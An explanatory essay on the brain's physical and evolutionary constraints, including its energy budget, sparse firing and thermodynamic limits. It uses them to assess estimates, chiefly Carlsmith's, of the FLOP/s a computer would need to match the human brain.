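# Physical and evolutionary constraints on the brain, and what they imply for the computing power a machine needs to match it

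## What it means to call the brain an efficient computer

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, as much power as a dim light bulb. It controls a body, recognises faces, holds conversations and proves theorems. Computers now do many of these things too, with quite different parts and usually much more electricity. People have long asked how large a computer would have to be to do all of them, and they usually try to answer by estimating how much computing the brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) is an unusually systematic attempt, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

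Estimates of the computing power a machine needs to match the brain are hard to interpret because the brain evolved under limits that engineers can partly escape. Some people conclude that a machine could do the same work with much less computation. Others conclude that strict limits produced an unusually good computer, which will be hard for machines to match. Both groups talk about the brain's "efficiency", but they often mean different things by it.

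### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the inside about 70 millivolts below the outside. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it rises by about 15 millivolts, it reaches a threshold at which channels in the membrane open. Ions then rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This all-or-nothing jump is called a spike.

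The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, most of which meet the dendrites of other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives, calcium flows into the axon's ending and can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across a gap of about 20 nanometres and open channels in the receiving cell. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. Neuroscientists often summarise the strength of this effect as one number, the synaptic weight, and attribute much of learning to changes in these weights.

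For years the standard estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find no original study for it. The usual figure is now 86 billion, which comes from a team's 2009 count of four male brains. Goriely calculated that four brains support an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion, at 95% confidence. A second team used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion, with a confidence interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals don't overlap, and there is no agreed explanation why. The difference hardly matters for an estimate of computing power, because both ends round to 10^11 and the other numbers in the estimate are much less certain.

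Synapses are harder to count. Most estimates put 1,000 to 10,000 on the average neuron, and 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. Data on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, provide a rough check. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses densities of 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which works out to 17,500 synapses per neuron. Multiplying by his estimate of 19 billion cortical neurons gives about 3 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex alone, which is within the usual range for the whole brain.

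People estimating the brain's computing power have erred most about how often neurons fire. A busy neuron can exceed 100 spikes per second, and many older estimates used 100 as the average. But electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Lennie instead calculated how many spikes the brain's energy supply could support, and got an average of 0.16 spikes per second per cortical neuron. When he set every uncertain quantity to lower the energy needed per spike, he still got only 0.94. Carlsmith gives this energy argument the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, while granting that 10 is possible.

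The power supply is the best known of the four. Lennie cites a median consumption of 77 milligrams of glucose per minute in young adults, which at about 16 kilojoules per gram comes to 20 watts; *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25 watts. That is about a fifth of the body's energy, though the brain makes up only about a fiftieth of the body's weight. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory analyzed brain-imaging studies and found that the brain used only about 5% more energy during a task than at rest.

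### From spikes to FLOP/s

Engineers rate computers by how much arithmetic they do per second, measured in FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format much like scientific notation. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, does up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, a billion-dollar project, does about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

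A FLOP/s figure for the brain is the number of operations per second that would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks. The brain itself doesn't perform floating-point operations. The figure leaves out memory and how fast data can move from memory to the arithmetic units. Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough of both, but real computers often don't.

His main method starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second across the brain. The simplest model of an arrival adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one operation. He allows up to 100 operations per arrival to cover some models of learning and the way a spike's effect builds and fades over some milliseconds. The total is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

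Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. A simple threshold rule, updated every ten milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which model the channels in the membrane, take about a million FLOP/s per neuron when updated every tenth of a millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, this again gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The agreement means less than it seems to, because Carlsmith says he did not choose the low and high ends independently.

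This arithmetic depends heavily on counting a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before adding any detail. Some researchers also think single neurons do far more than these models include. One group trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical cell, and the network needed about ten million operations per millisecond. Scaled up to a whole brain, that is 10^21 FLOP/s.

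Weighing all this along with three other methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He is a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that the ones he reached may lean towards low numbers. His estimates are of how much computing power is enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing example is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge carefully, you might become convinced that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you wouldn't learn the smallest number that would work.

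The brain might use far more resources than it needs for its computation, or it might use so few that no engineer could remove any without impairing its function.

### Four things "efficient" can mean

In its most familiar sense, efficiency means energy efficiency, measured in useful operations or bits processed per joule. Jamadar (2025) uses this sense when calling the brain "remarkably energy-efficient considering its computational power". Even in this sense, whether the brain counts as efficient depends on the comparison. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, note that engineers regard the brain as a low-energy computer, but that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times more energy than the physical minimum. These claims can both be true, since the brain may use less energy than today's machines and still use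 far more than thermodynamics requires.

Operation efficiency measures how few operations a system needs to do a given task at a given level of performance, regardless of how much energy each operation uses. This is the sense of efficiency that matters for deciding how big a computer to build.

Efficiency can also refer to space, meaning how much computing fits in a given volume. Brains do well here, partly because, as *Making BREAD* points out, their wiring runs in three dimensions, while the wiring of electronic chips has mostly run in layers. Finally, sample efficiency refers to how little experience a system needs to learn a skill to a given level.

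A program can have high operation efficiency and still waste energy. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a chip may use about 0.02 picojoules to add two 32-bit numbers, and about 1,300 picojoules, some 64,000 times as much, to fetch them from memory. Suppose one program fetches two numbers from memory and adds them once. It has perfect operation efficiency and uses about 1,300 picojoules. A second program already has the numbers beside the adder but needlessly repeats the addition a hundred times. Its operation efficiency is a hundred times worse, yet it uses only about 2 picojoules. Comparing the programs by energy use alone would wrongly suggest that the second has the better algorithm.

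Similarly, a system can perform well without having learned efficiently. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger at the board game Go than any human player after playing 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

Nobody has measured how many operations the brain performs, so any figure for its operations per joule rests on an assumed number. At 20 watts and 10^15 operations per second, the brain gets 5 × 10^13 operations out of each joule. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second gives anything from 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15, a ten-thousandfold uncertainty. Assuming more operations for the same behaviour also makes the brain look more efficient per joule but less efficient per task. If the brain really performed 10^17 operations per second on tasks that 10^13 could handle, its hardware would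 be extremely energy-efficient and its algorithms very wasteful.

### Waste or thrift

Carlsmith lists constraints that evolution faced and that apply much less to human designers. He credits the suggestion to Dario Amodei, at the time a technical adviser to the foundation. The list covers:

- the brain's volume;
- its energy consumption;
- the growth and maintenance it has to perform, since an organism builds itself from the inside;
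- the size of the genome that has to encode it;
- the slow and unreliable elements it has to work with;
- the lack of any chance to redesign the system from scratch.

Computers can be larger, faster and more reliable than brains, and they can use more power. External machines build them from plans that can take up as much memory as the designers like, and the designers can discard an existing architecture and start again.

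One can argue from this list that the brain is wasteful. If much of its activity serves to cope with bad parts, limited space or an inherited layout, a machine without those constraints could skip it. Carlsmith raises this possibility, suggesting that someone who understood the brain's overall organisation might see that much of what it does is comparatively easy for a computer. He gives this as one of several reasons his range may be too high, and on balance he finds them stronger than the reasons it may be too low.

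The same list also supports the opposite argument, that the brain's methods should be very good. Energy was scarce and spikes used a lot of it, so an animal whose circuits did the same job with fewer spikes had more energy for other things. Hundreds of millions of years of this selection should have left very efficient methods, and having more energy available doesn't give an engineer better ones. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed leaned this way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him that evolution works by adding complexity and that there are good reasons for the complexity. The computer scientist Paul Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the best possible and also use most of the brain. Even if he is right about only a few tasks, this matters a lot, because a machine that can do everything a brain can do needs enough computing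 power for those tasks too.

Neither argument works as it stands. A constraint can make a system slow, large or energy-intensive without making it take more steps; long division has the same number of steps whether you write quickly or slowly. The argument that the brain is wasteful therefore has to show that each constraint added operations. The argument that the brain is efficient relies on natural selection having favored brains that needed less food, but saving food doesn't necessarily reduce the number of operations a digital computer would need to do the same work. For instance, two electrical currents add together when they flow into the same wire. A cell that adds its inputs this way uses almost no extra energy to do so, but a computer that imitates the cell has to perform every addition as an operation.

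We can assess each constraint separately by imagining it lifted and asking what changes. The task might need fewer operations. It might need the same number of operations but less energy or hardware. Or nothing might change, because the constraint never had much effect or because machines are subject to it too. Only the first outcome lowers the FLOP/s that a machine needs. The saving factor is the number of operations needed before the constraint is lifted divided by the number needed after, so a factor of 1 means no saving.

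Suppose a circuit uses thirty neurons to hold one value only because a single neuron is too unreliable. Replacing them with one reliable part would reduce that circuit's operations by a factor of 30. But if such circuits account for only half of the brain's operations, the factor for the whole brain is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30), or just under 2. That would lower an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to about 5 × 10^14, a small change when the range of estimates spans four powers of ten. A constraint could lower the estimate by a factor of ten only if it were responsible for at least nine tenths of the brain's operations.

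## The energy budget and how it limits neural activity

Neurons use much of the brain's 20 watts to pump ions across their membranes. The energy comes from glucose, which cells break down to make ATP, the small molecule they use directly as fuel. One molecule of glucose yields about 30 of ATP. A protein in the membrane, the sodium-potassium pump, uses one ATP to push three sodium ions out of the cell. This keeps sodium scarce inside, so sodium rushes in whenever a suitable channel opens. A spike therefore runs on stored energy, which the pump restores afterwards using ATP.

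Sodium also enters neurons without a spike. Membranes leak, so the pump has to keep running even in a silent neuron to hold its resting voltage. At synapses that excite the receiving cell, the neurotransmitter glutamate opens channels that let in more sodium. Cells also use energy to recycle neurotransmitter and for upkeep that researchers call housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out proteins and fats and carrying materials along axons and dendrites.

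The brain's total energy use follows its number of synapses quite closely. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) compares energy use with synapse density at different ages. Both change a lot as a brain develops, but their ratio stays nearly constant within a species and brain region. In primate cortex, the ratio is about 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. This is the tissue's total energy use divided by its number of synapses, so it includes the energy used by axons and resting membranes.

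### How researchers divide up the energy

Researchers mostly calculate each process's share of the energy, because measuring the processes separately in a living brain is hard. Most later budgets build on the one in Attwell and Laughlin (2001), *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*. They used anatomical and electrical data from rodents to estimate how much sodium enters a neuron during each process, then calculated the ATP needed to pump it back out. Assuming that neurons fire an average of 4 spikes per second, they estimated that spikes use 47% of the signalling energy, currents at the receiving side of synapses 34%, resting potentials 13% and glutamate recycling 3%.

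Attwell and Laughlin's figure for spikes was too high because they applied a factor measured in squid to rodents. During a spike, sodium flows into the cell and potassium flows out. If the two flows overlap, they partly cancel, and the cell has to let in extra sodium to reach the same voltage. In the squid's giant axon, sodium entry is about four times the theoretical minimum. Later recordings from neurons in the mammalian cortex gave a factor of only 1.24. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) recalculated the budget with this value. Spikes fell to 21% of signalling energy, while synaptic currents rose to 50% and resting potentials to 20%.

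This correction also lowered the predicted signalling energy by about a third, to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute. Direct measurements of rat cortex give a total of 33 to 50. Housekeeping has to make up the difference, but estimates of its share range from 25% to 50% of total energy use, which would put the predicted total between 27 and 41. The budget is therefore compatible with the measurements, but this agreement depends heavily on housekeeping, the least certain item in the budget.

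These shares apply to grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses. White matter consists mainly of long axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a more recent budget in which signalling takes about 70% of the energy in grey matter and only 18% in white matter, where resting potentials take 58%.

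### From glucose to spikes

Attwell and Laughlin assumed a firing rate and calculated the energy it needed. Lennie started from the energy supply and calculated the firing rate it could support, which was 0.16 spikes per second.

Lennie first estimated how much energy one spike uses by scaling up figures from rodents. A human cortical neuron has about 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex, two and a half times as much as a rodent's, and he assumed that half of its 17,500 synapses fail to respond to any given spike. He got 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike. Just over half of this energy goes to the currents that the spike causes in other neurons, and about a third goes to sending the spike along the axon.

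Brain scans show that resting human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. Multiplying this by 30 ATP per glucose and 475 grams of neocortex gives the ATP supply on the top line below. Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump cut the tissue's energy use by about half, so Lennie assigned half the supply to the pump. He then subtracted what the pump uses to maintain resting potentials in neurons and in glia, the brain's supporting cells.

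| Item | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Total supply to the neocortex | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| Available to the sodium-potassium pump | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Needed for resting potentials | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Left for spikes and the currents they cause | 3.9 × 10^20 |

The pump uses 2.2 billion of the 2.4 billion ATP needed per spike, so it uses about 4.2 × 10^19 ATP when each of the 19 billion cortical neurons fires once. Dividing the bottom line of the table by this number gives the average neuron a limit of a little over nine spikes per minute, or 0.16 per second.

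This number is the small difference between two large quantities, so it is sensitive to errors in both. If the pump used 40% of the energy supply instead of half, the sustainable rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. The highest published figure for glucose use gives a rate of 0.51. Lennie also took his estimate of the energy needed to send a spike from Attwell and Laughlin, including the squid factor. Replacing that factor with 1.24 reduces the energy per spike by about a quarter and raises the rate to roughly 0.22.

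None of these changes brings the rate close to the 4 spikes per second that Quanta Magazine gives as the average for human neurons, which is also the rate Attwell and Laughlin assumed for rodents. Rats can sustain a higher rate than humans because, according to Lennie, a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while each gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose. He calculated that at an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the human neocortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body.

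Some neurons can fire rapidly within an average of 0.16 spikes per second if most are nearly silent. Lennie counted 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. The energy supply can support that rate in one cortical neuron in 312 if all the others are silent. The proportion can be temporarily higher in one area. Visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when a person watches a flickering pattern than in darkness, and Lennie estimated that this supports strong signals in between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of its neurons. But if 3% of the neurons in every active area were signalling strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once. Lennie suggested that the brain needs attention partly to direct its limited energy to the areas that a task requires.

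Levy and Calvert divided the budget differently, by what the energy accomplishes. They counted spikes and transmitter release as communication, and defined computation as what a neuron does when it combines its inputs and reaches the threshold for firing. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at twice that figure and communication at just over 20 times computation. These results depend on where one draws the line between the two and on many uncertain inputs.

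### Why a fixed budget favours sparse activity

Neuroscientists call activity sparse when only a small proportion of neurons fire at any time. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) explained why sparse activity can be the best use of limited energy.

Consider a neuron that either fires or stays silent in each short time step. If it fires with probability p, independently each time, it can convey at most

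H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per step. This is largest at p = 1/2, when the neuron conveys one full bit. Quanta Magazine describes the same result in terms of rates: a neuron that can fire at most 500 times per second conveys the most information at 250.

Now suppose that a silent step costs one unit of energy and a spike costs r units. The average cost of a step is (1 − p) + rp. To get the most bits per unit of energy, one divides H(p) by this cost and finds the p that makes the result largest. It satisfies

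p = (1 − p)^r.

If firing uses no more energy than silence, r is 1 and the best p is still 1/2. If firing uses ten times as much, the best p falls to about 0.17, and at a hundred times it is about 0.033. In the last case the neuron conveys only 0.21 bits per step, but it uses an average of 4.3 units of energy per step, compared with 50.5 for a neuron that fires half the time. It therefore conveys about two and a half times as many bits for the same energy. Firing even less would not help, because the neuron would still use energy to maintain its resting potential while conveying almost nothing.

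Levy and Baxter found a general result of the same form in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*. When firing takes more energy, neurons must fire at a lower average rate to transmit information efficiently, whether their outputs are graded or all-or-nothing. Lennie applied this kind of analysis to his own figures for energy use. A strong signal uses more than a hundred times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential for the same 200 milliseconds, so the most efficient proportion of active neurons is about 3%. That is close to his estimate for busy visual cortex, which he had reached from glucose measurements without assuming that the brain is efficient.

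The match is encouraging, but the argument assumes that neurons are noiseless and independent, which real neurons are not. When many neurons receive the same input, they tend to fluctuate together, so their combined spikes carry less information than they would if the neurons were independent. Barta and Kostal (2024), in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, simulated a small patch of cortex with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. The inhibitory neurons reduced the shared fluctuations, but they also used energy, and the excitatory neurons needed stronger input to fire at the same rate. When inputs were strongly correlated, the network with inhibition still transmitted more information per ATP than one without it. So selection for energy efficiency can add neurons and spikes to a circuit as well as remove them, and a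 machine that copied the circuit would need computing power for the added ones too.

### What happens when the budget shrinks

If energy limits what the cortex does, food scarcity should change cortical activity. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, kept adult male mice on short rations for two to three weeks, reducing them to 85% of their body weight. The mice could eat until full before each recording, so that the results would reflect long-term scarcity rather than immediate hunger. The researchers then recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films and moving stripes.

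Excitatory synaptic currents were 29% smaller in underfed mice than in well-fed mice, and the researchers calculated that reversing them took 29% less ATP. To check this, they blocked ATP production and used a fluorescent sensor to track how quickly the cells used up their remaining ATP. The underfed mice's cells used it up more slowly.

The neurons nevertheless fired as often as before. Their electrical resistance had gone up by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. Weaker inputs could therefore still make them fire, but so could random fluctuations. Neurons in this area normally respond best to edges at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they responded to a 32% wider range of angles. The mice also got worse at telling similar images apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that fat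 tissue releases, restored the precision of the neurons' responses. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that the effect depends on sex, so females may react differently.

This experiment makes it harder to infer the number of operations from an energy budget. Both groups of mice had about the same number of spikes, so an estimate based on spikes arriving at synapses would give them the same FLOP/s. But one group saw more precisely by using larger currents, which take more energy. Computers have a rough equivalent in the number of digits they use for each value. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes more energy than adding two 8-bit numbers, but each counts as one operation.

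Some of these energy savings seem to be permanent in human neurons. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) reviews a class of inhibitory neurons that fire very rapidly and therefore use a lot of energy. Compared with the same cells in rodents, the human ones have higher electrical resistance and a lower threshold for firing, so smaller currents can trigger a spike. Between 60% and 80% of them have myelin on their axons, against 25% to 40% in mice, which reduces the energy needed to send each spike. The review infers the savings from these properties, and describes several of them only as likely. Human cells of this type also have fewer dendritic branches, which leaves less room for synapses and so for combining inputs. The human cortex seems to compensate with a larger proportion of inhibitory neurons.

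The brain's energy use rises by only about 5% during a task, but the task may need more than a twentieth of the brain's computing power. Jamadar and colleagues point out that while the areas involved in a task use more energy, others, which are active when the mind wanders, use less. The net increase therefore understates how much activity has shifted between areas. And since spikes account for only about 13% of the cortex's energy in Lennie's budget, a 5% rise in the total could support nearly 40% more spikes if it all went to them.

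Even a small increase in energy use can matter to an animal that struggles to find food. If concentrating raises the brain's energy use by 5%, twenty days of continuous concentration would use an extra day's worth of the brain's energy. Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that mental fatigue probably evolved to limit energy use when food was scarce, and that people no longer need this limit as much. If so, a machine could do without it and work more hours with the same computing power.

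### What scarce energy means for a machine

Carlsmith's main estimate of the brain's computing power counts spikes arriving at synapses, so it scales with the average firing rate. Multiplying Lennie's figures for neurons, synapses and firing rate gives about 5 × 10^13 arrivals per second in the neocortex. With the 100 spikes per second assumed in many older estimates, the result would be over 3 × 10^16. Limited energy keeps firing rates low, which is a large part of why the estimate is not higher.

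The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore already reflects the saving. Lowering it because the brain was short of energy would be a mistake, since the shortage made the brain do less, not more. Removing the limit on communication would not lower the estimate much either. If sending signals along axons took no energy, the cortex would save most of the energy in Levy and Calvert's account, but the receiving neurons would still have as many inputs to combine.

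A machine benefits from sparse activity only if it can skip the silent synapses. One that updated every synapse each millisecond would perform about 6,000 times as many updates as there are arriving spikes. It would also have to store every synapse's weight, including those it rarely uses. Some ways of saving energy in a brain would not reduce the arithmetic on an ordinary computer. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* describes artificial networks that, when trained to use little simulated energy, learned to predict their inputs and cancel out the expected part. A brain that did this would use less ATP, but an ordinary computer running such a network would still multiply by every weight at every step, even when the signals were close to zero.

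A machine with several kilowatts doesn't need to maximise bits per joule, so it could let its units be active half the time and manage with fewer of them. Whether that would save operations depends on whether they are counted per neuron or per spike. The simple neuron above gives a rough estimate. If a spike uses a hundred times as much energy as silence, a neuron that maximises bits per joule conveys 0.21 bits per step, while one active half the time conveys a full bit. The machine could then replace roughly every five neurons with one, but the smaller group would produce about three times as many spikes in total.

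If each spike still went to as many recipients as before, the number of arrivals would triple, and the denser design would be worse. If the number of recipients shrank along with the group, arrivals would fall by about a third, a reduction by a factor of 1.5. Only a machine that updates every connection at every step would gain a lot. With about a fifth as many neurons and a fifth as many connections per neuron, it would perform about 22 times fewer updates. But such a machine would otherwise need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for a whole brain, so dividing by 22 leaves 5 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^16, still above the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

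This comparison covers how much information a group of neurons can convey, not what it can compute, and a smaller, busier group might be better or worse at a particular task. Still, for estimates that count only the spikes that arrive, a saving factor close to 1 looks like the best guess for energy.

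## How far the brain is from the thermodynamic limits

Some estimates put the brain's energy use within a factor of about ten of the minimum that physics allows for its work, and others put it 100 million times above that minimum. The estimates mostly use similar figures for how much energy neurons use, but compare them with different minimums.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. Take a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and reset it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell could have been in two states and can now be in only one, so its entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the number of possible states, has fallen by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy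 to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell lost. Adding an amount of entropy S to surroundings at temperature T takes TS of heat. Erasing one bit therefore gives off at least kT ln 2, which physicists call the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it comes to

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy per erasure gives about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Cold weather doesn't raise this number. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the relevant temperature is that of the skull and blood, because the brain has to lose its heat through them.

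The brain could reach this ceiling only if it used all its energy to erase bits with perfect efficiency. But much of its energy goes to upkeep, and Riedel points out that most of what happens inside cells generates entropy without computing anything.

The ceiling also applies only to operations that lose information. If you add 3 and 5 and keep only the 8, you can't tell whether you started with 3 and 5 or with 2 and 6. If you keep the 3 as well, you can work out the 5, so the operation is reversible and Landauer's argument doesn't require it to give off any heat. In theory one can do any computation this way, and Riedel cites a method from 1989 that makes large computations only two or three times slower. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that this saves anything. He argues in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that a reversible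 computer has to store whatever it needs to undo its work, and must erase all of this before anyone can use the computer again. Riedel disagrees because the computer can clear its intermediate results by running backwards, and the inputs and outputs it must still erase are usually much smaller.

### From erasures to FLOP/s

Carlsmith's "limit method" uses the ceiling to set an upper bound on the computing power a machine needs to match the brain. This bound would be simple to calculate if the brain did the same arithmetic as a computer. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts could power at most 9 × 10^20 such multiplications per second. Existing multiplier circuits also erase intermediate results. The most efficient designs erase about 512 bits in total per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

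But the brain might do the equivalent of many FLOPs for each bit it erases. Factoring the product of two primes, for example, loses no information, because only one pair of primes gives that product. In principle it needs no erasures, yet a digital computer needs a huge number of FLOPs to do it when the primes are large. Carlsmith therefore also has to assume that every useful step in the brain gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that step.

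The brain plausibly gives off far more heat than the Landauer limit requires. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, which is 36 times the limit, and a typical cortical spike gives off 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, a machine would need less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s to match it.

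The claim that one FLOP is enough for each step rests more on expert intuition. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, says that computing systems generally erase about one bit per operation. He sees no reason to expect the brain to do many complicated things with a bit before discarding it. That would require the brain to be close to thermodynamically reversible, which he thinks is very unlikely for something so large and warm.

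As Carlsmith admits, these arguments don't rely much on Landauer's principle. If neurons use many thousands of times kT for every useful step, it hardly matters whether the theoretical minimum is 0.69 kT or 5 kT.

Wolpert had the most technical reservations about the bound. Landauer's principle concerns the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation. The brain, however, constantly takes in new inputs and runs many calculations at once, and its total entropy changes little. Its bits are also correlated over long distances, and it exchanges heat with more than one reservoir. Wolpert thought a rigorous version would take a large research project. He still accepted the calculation as a first pass at the number of erasures, and expected it to substantially overestimate the brain's computation.

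Riedel was very convinced by the limit on erasures. He accepted the step from erasures to FLOP/s provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, and said he would find it fairly shocking if it couldn't. Kaplan thought the true figure was far lower. He compared the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election, but found the method useful as a reply to people who claim nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

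The bound casts some doubt on the highest estimates. The artificial network that imitates a single cortical cell would need 10^21 FLOP/s if scaled up to a whole brain. If the brain performed that many irreversible operations, its 20 watts would allow about seven bit erasures per operation, fewer than the eight needed to discard one 8-bit number. It is much more likely that the network imitates the cell inefficiently. The bound doesn't help in choosing between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

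### Cannell's case for a small gap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, claimed in late 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, according to his critic Jacob Cannell. Dividing the brain's 20 watts among 10^15 operations per second gives a similar number. Each operation then gets 2 × 10^-14 joules, about seven million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

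Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the gap between the brain and the thermodynamic limits is closer to a factor of ten. He wanted to know how far hardware could still improve after matching the brain. A gap of a million might leave room for two more decades of progress at the current rate, but a gap of ten would leave little.

Cannell's argument starts from the errors that heat causes in switches. A switch holds its state because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1, and random heat carries it over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, a barrier equal to the Landauer limit, about 0.018 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), fails half the time. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails once or twice in a hundred tries, and one of 1 electronvolt fails about once in 10^17. Cannell takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt as the realistic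 minimum for a switch.

He also thinks a synapse does much more than a single switch. In his account, a synapse that receives a spike multiplies the signal by a stored weight. The multiplication is analog, and the number of ions that cross the membrane represents the result. Because ions cross at random, a count that averages N fluctuates by roughly √N. To tell apart the 256 values of an 8-bit number, N has to be at least about 256², or 65,000. Cannell estimates that each multiplication takes about 100,000 ions at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 10,000 electronvolts in total, which is more than half a million times the Landauer limit. For a brain that does 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, he gets a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

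Sending signals also takes energy. Cannell models a wire or an axon as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each transfer of a bit from one tile to the next gives off the minimum energy for a switch. For all the brain's fibres, at an average of 10 bits per second, this adds about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable. Cannell puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts, and concludes that a brain of its size is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

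### Which steps survive

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes each of these steps. It argues that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but that a machine can recover much of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics therefore requires the loss of only kT ln 2, however reliable the memory is. Cannell replied that conventional computers and the brain both lose all of the energy. Both points are correct, so Cannell's minimum is not a law of thermodynamics, but it reasonably describes the machines that people know how to build.

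His figure for multiplication has the same weakness. Nothing in physics requires a multiplication to be analog, and DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts, which is the energy needed to erase both inputs. Cannell called this nonsense, because it ignores the circuits and wires that a multiplier needs. The answer depends on how much of the machinery one includes:

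| What one counts for an 8-bit multiplication | Electronvolts | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the two inputs, at the limit | 0.3 | 16 |
| Erasing 512 bits, at the limit | 9.5 | 512 |
| Switching 3,000 transistors at 1 electronvolt each | 3,000 | 160,000 |
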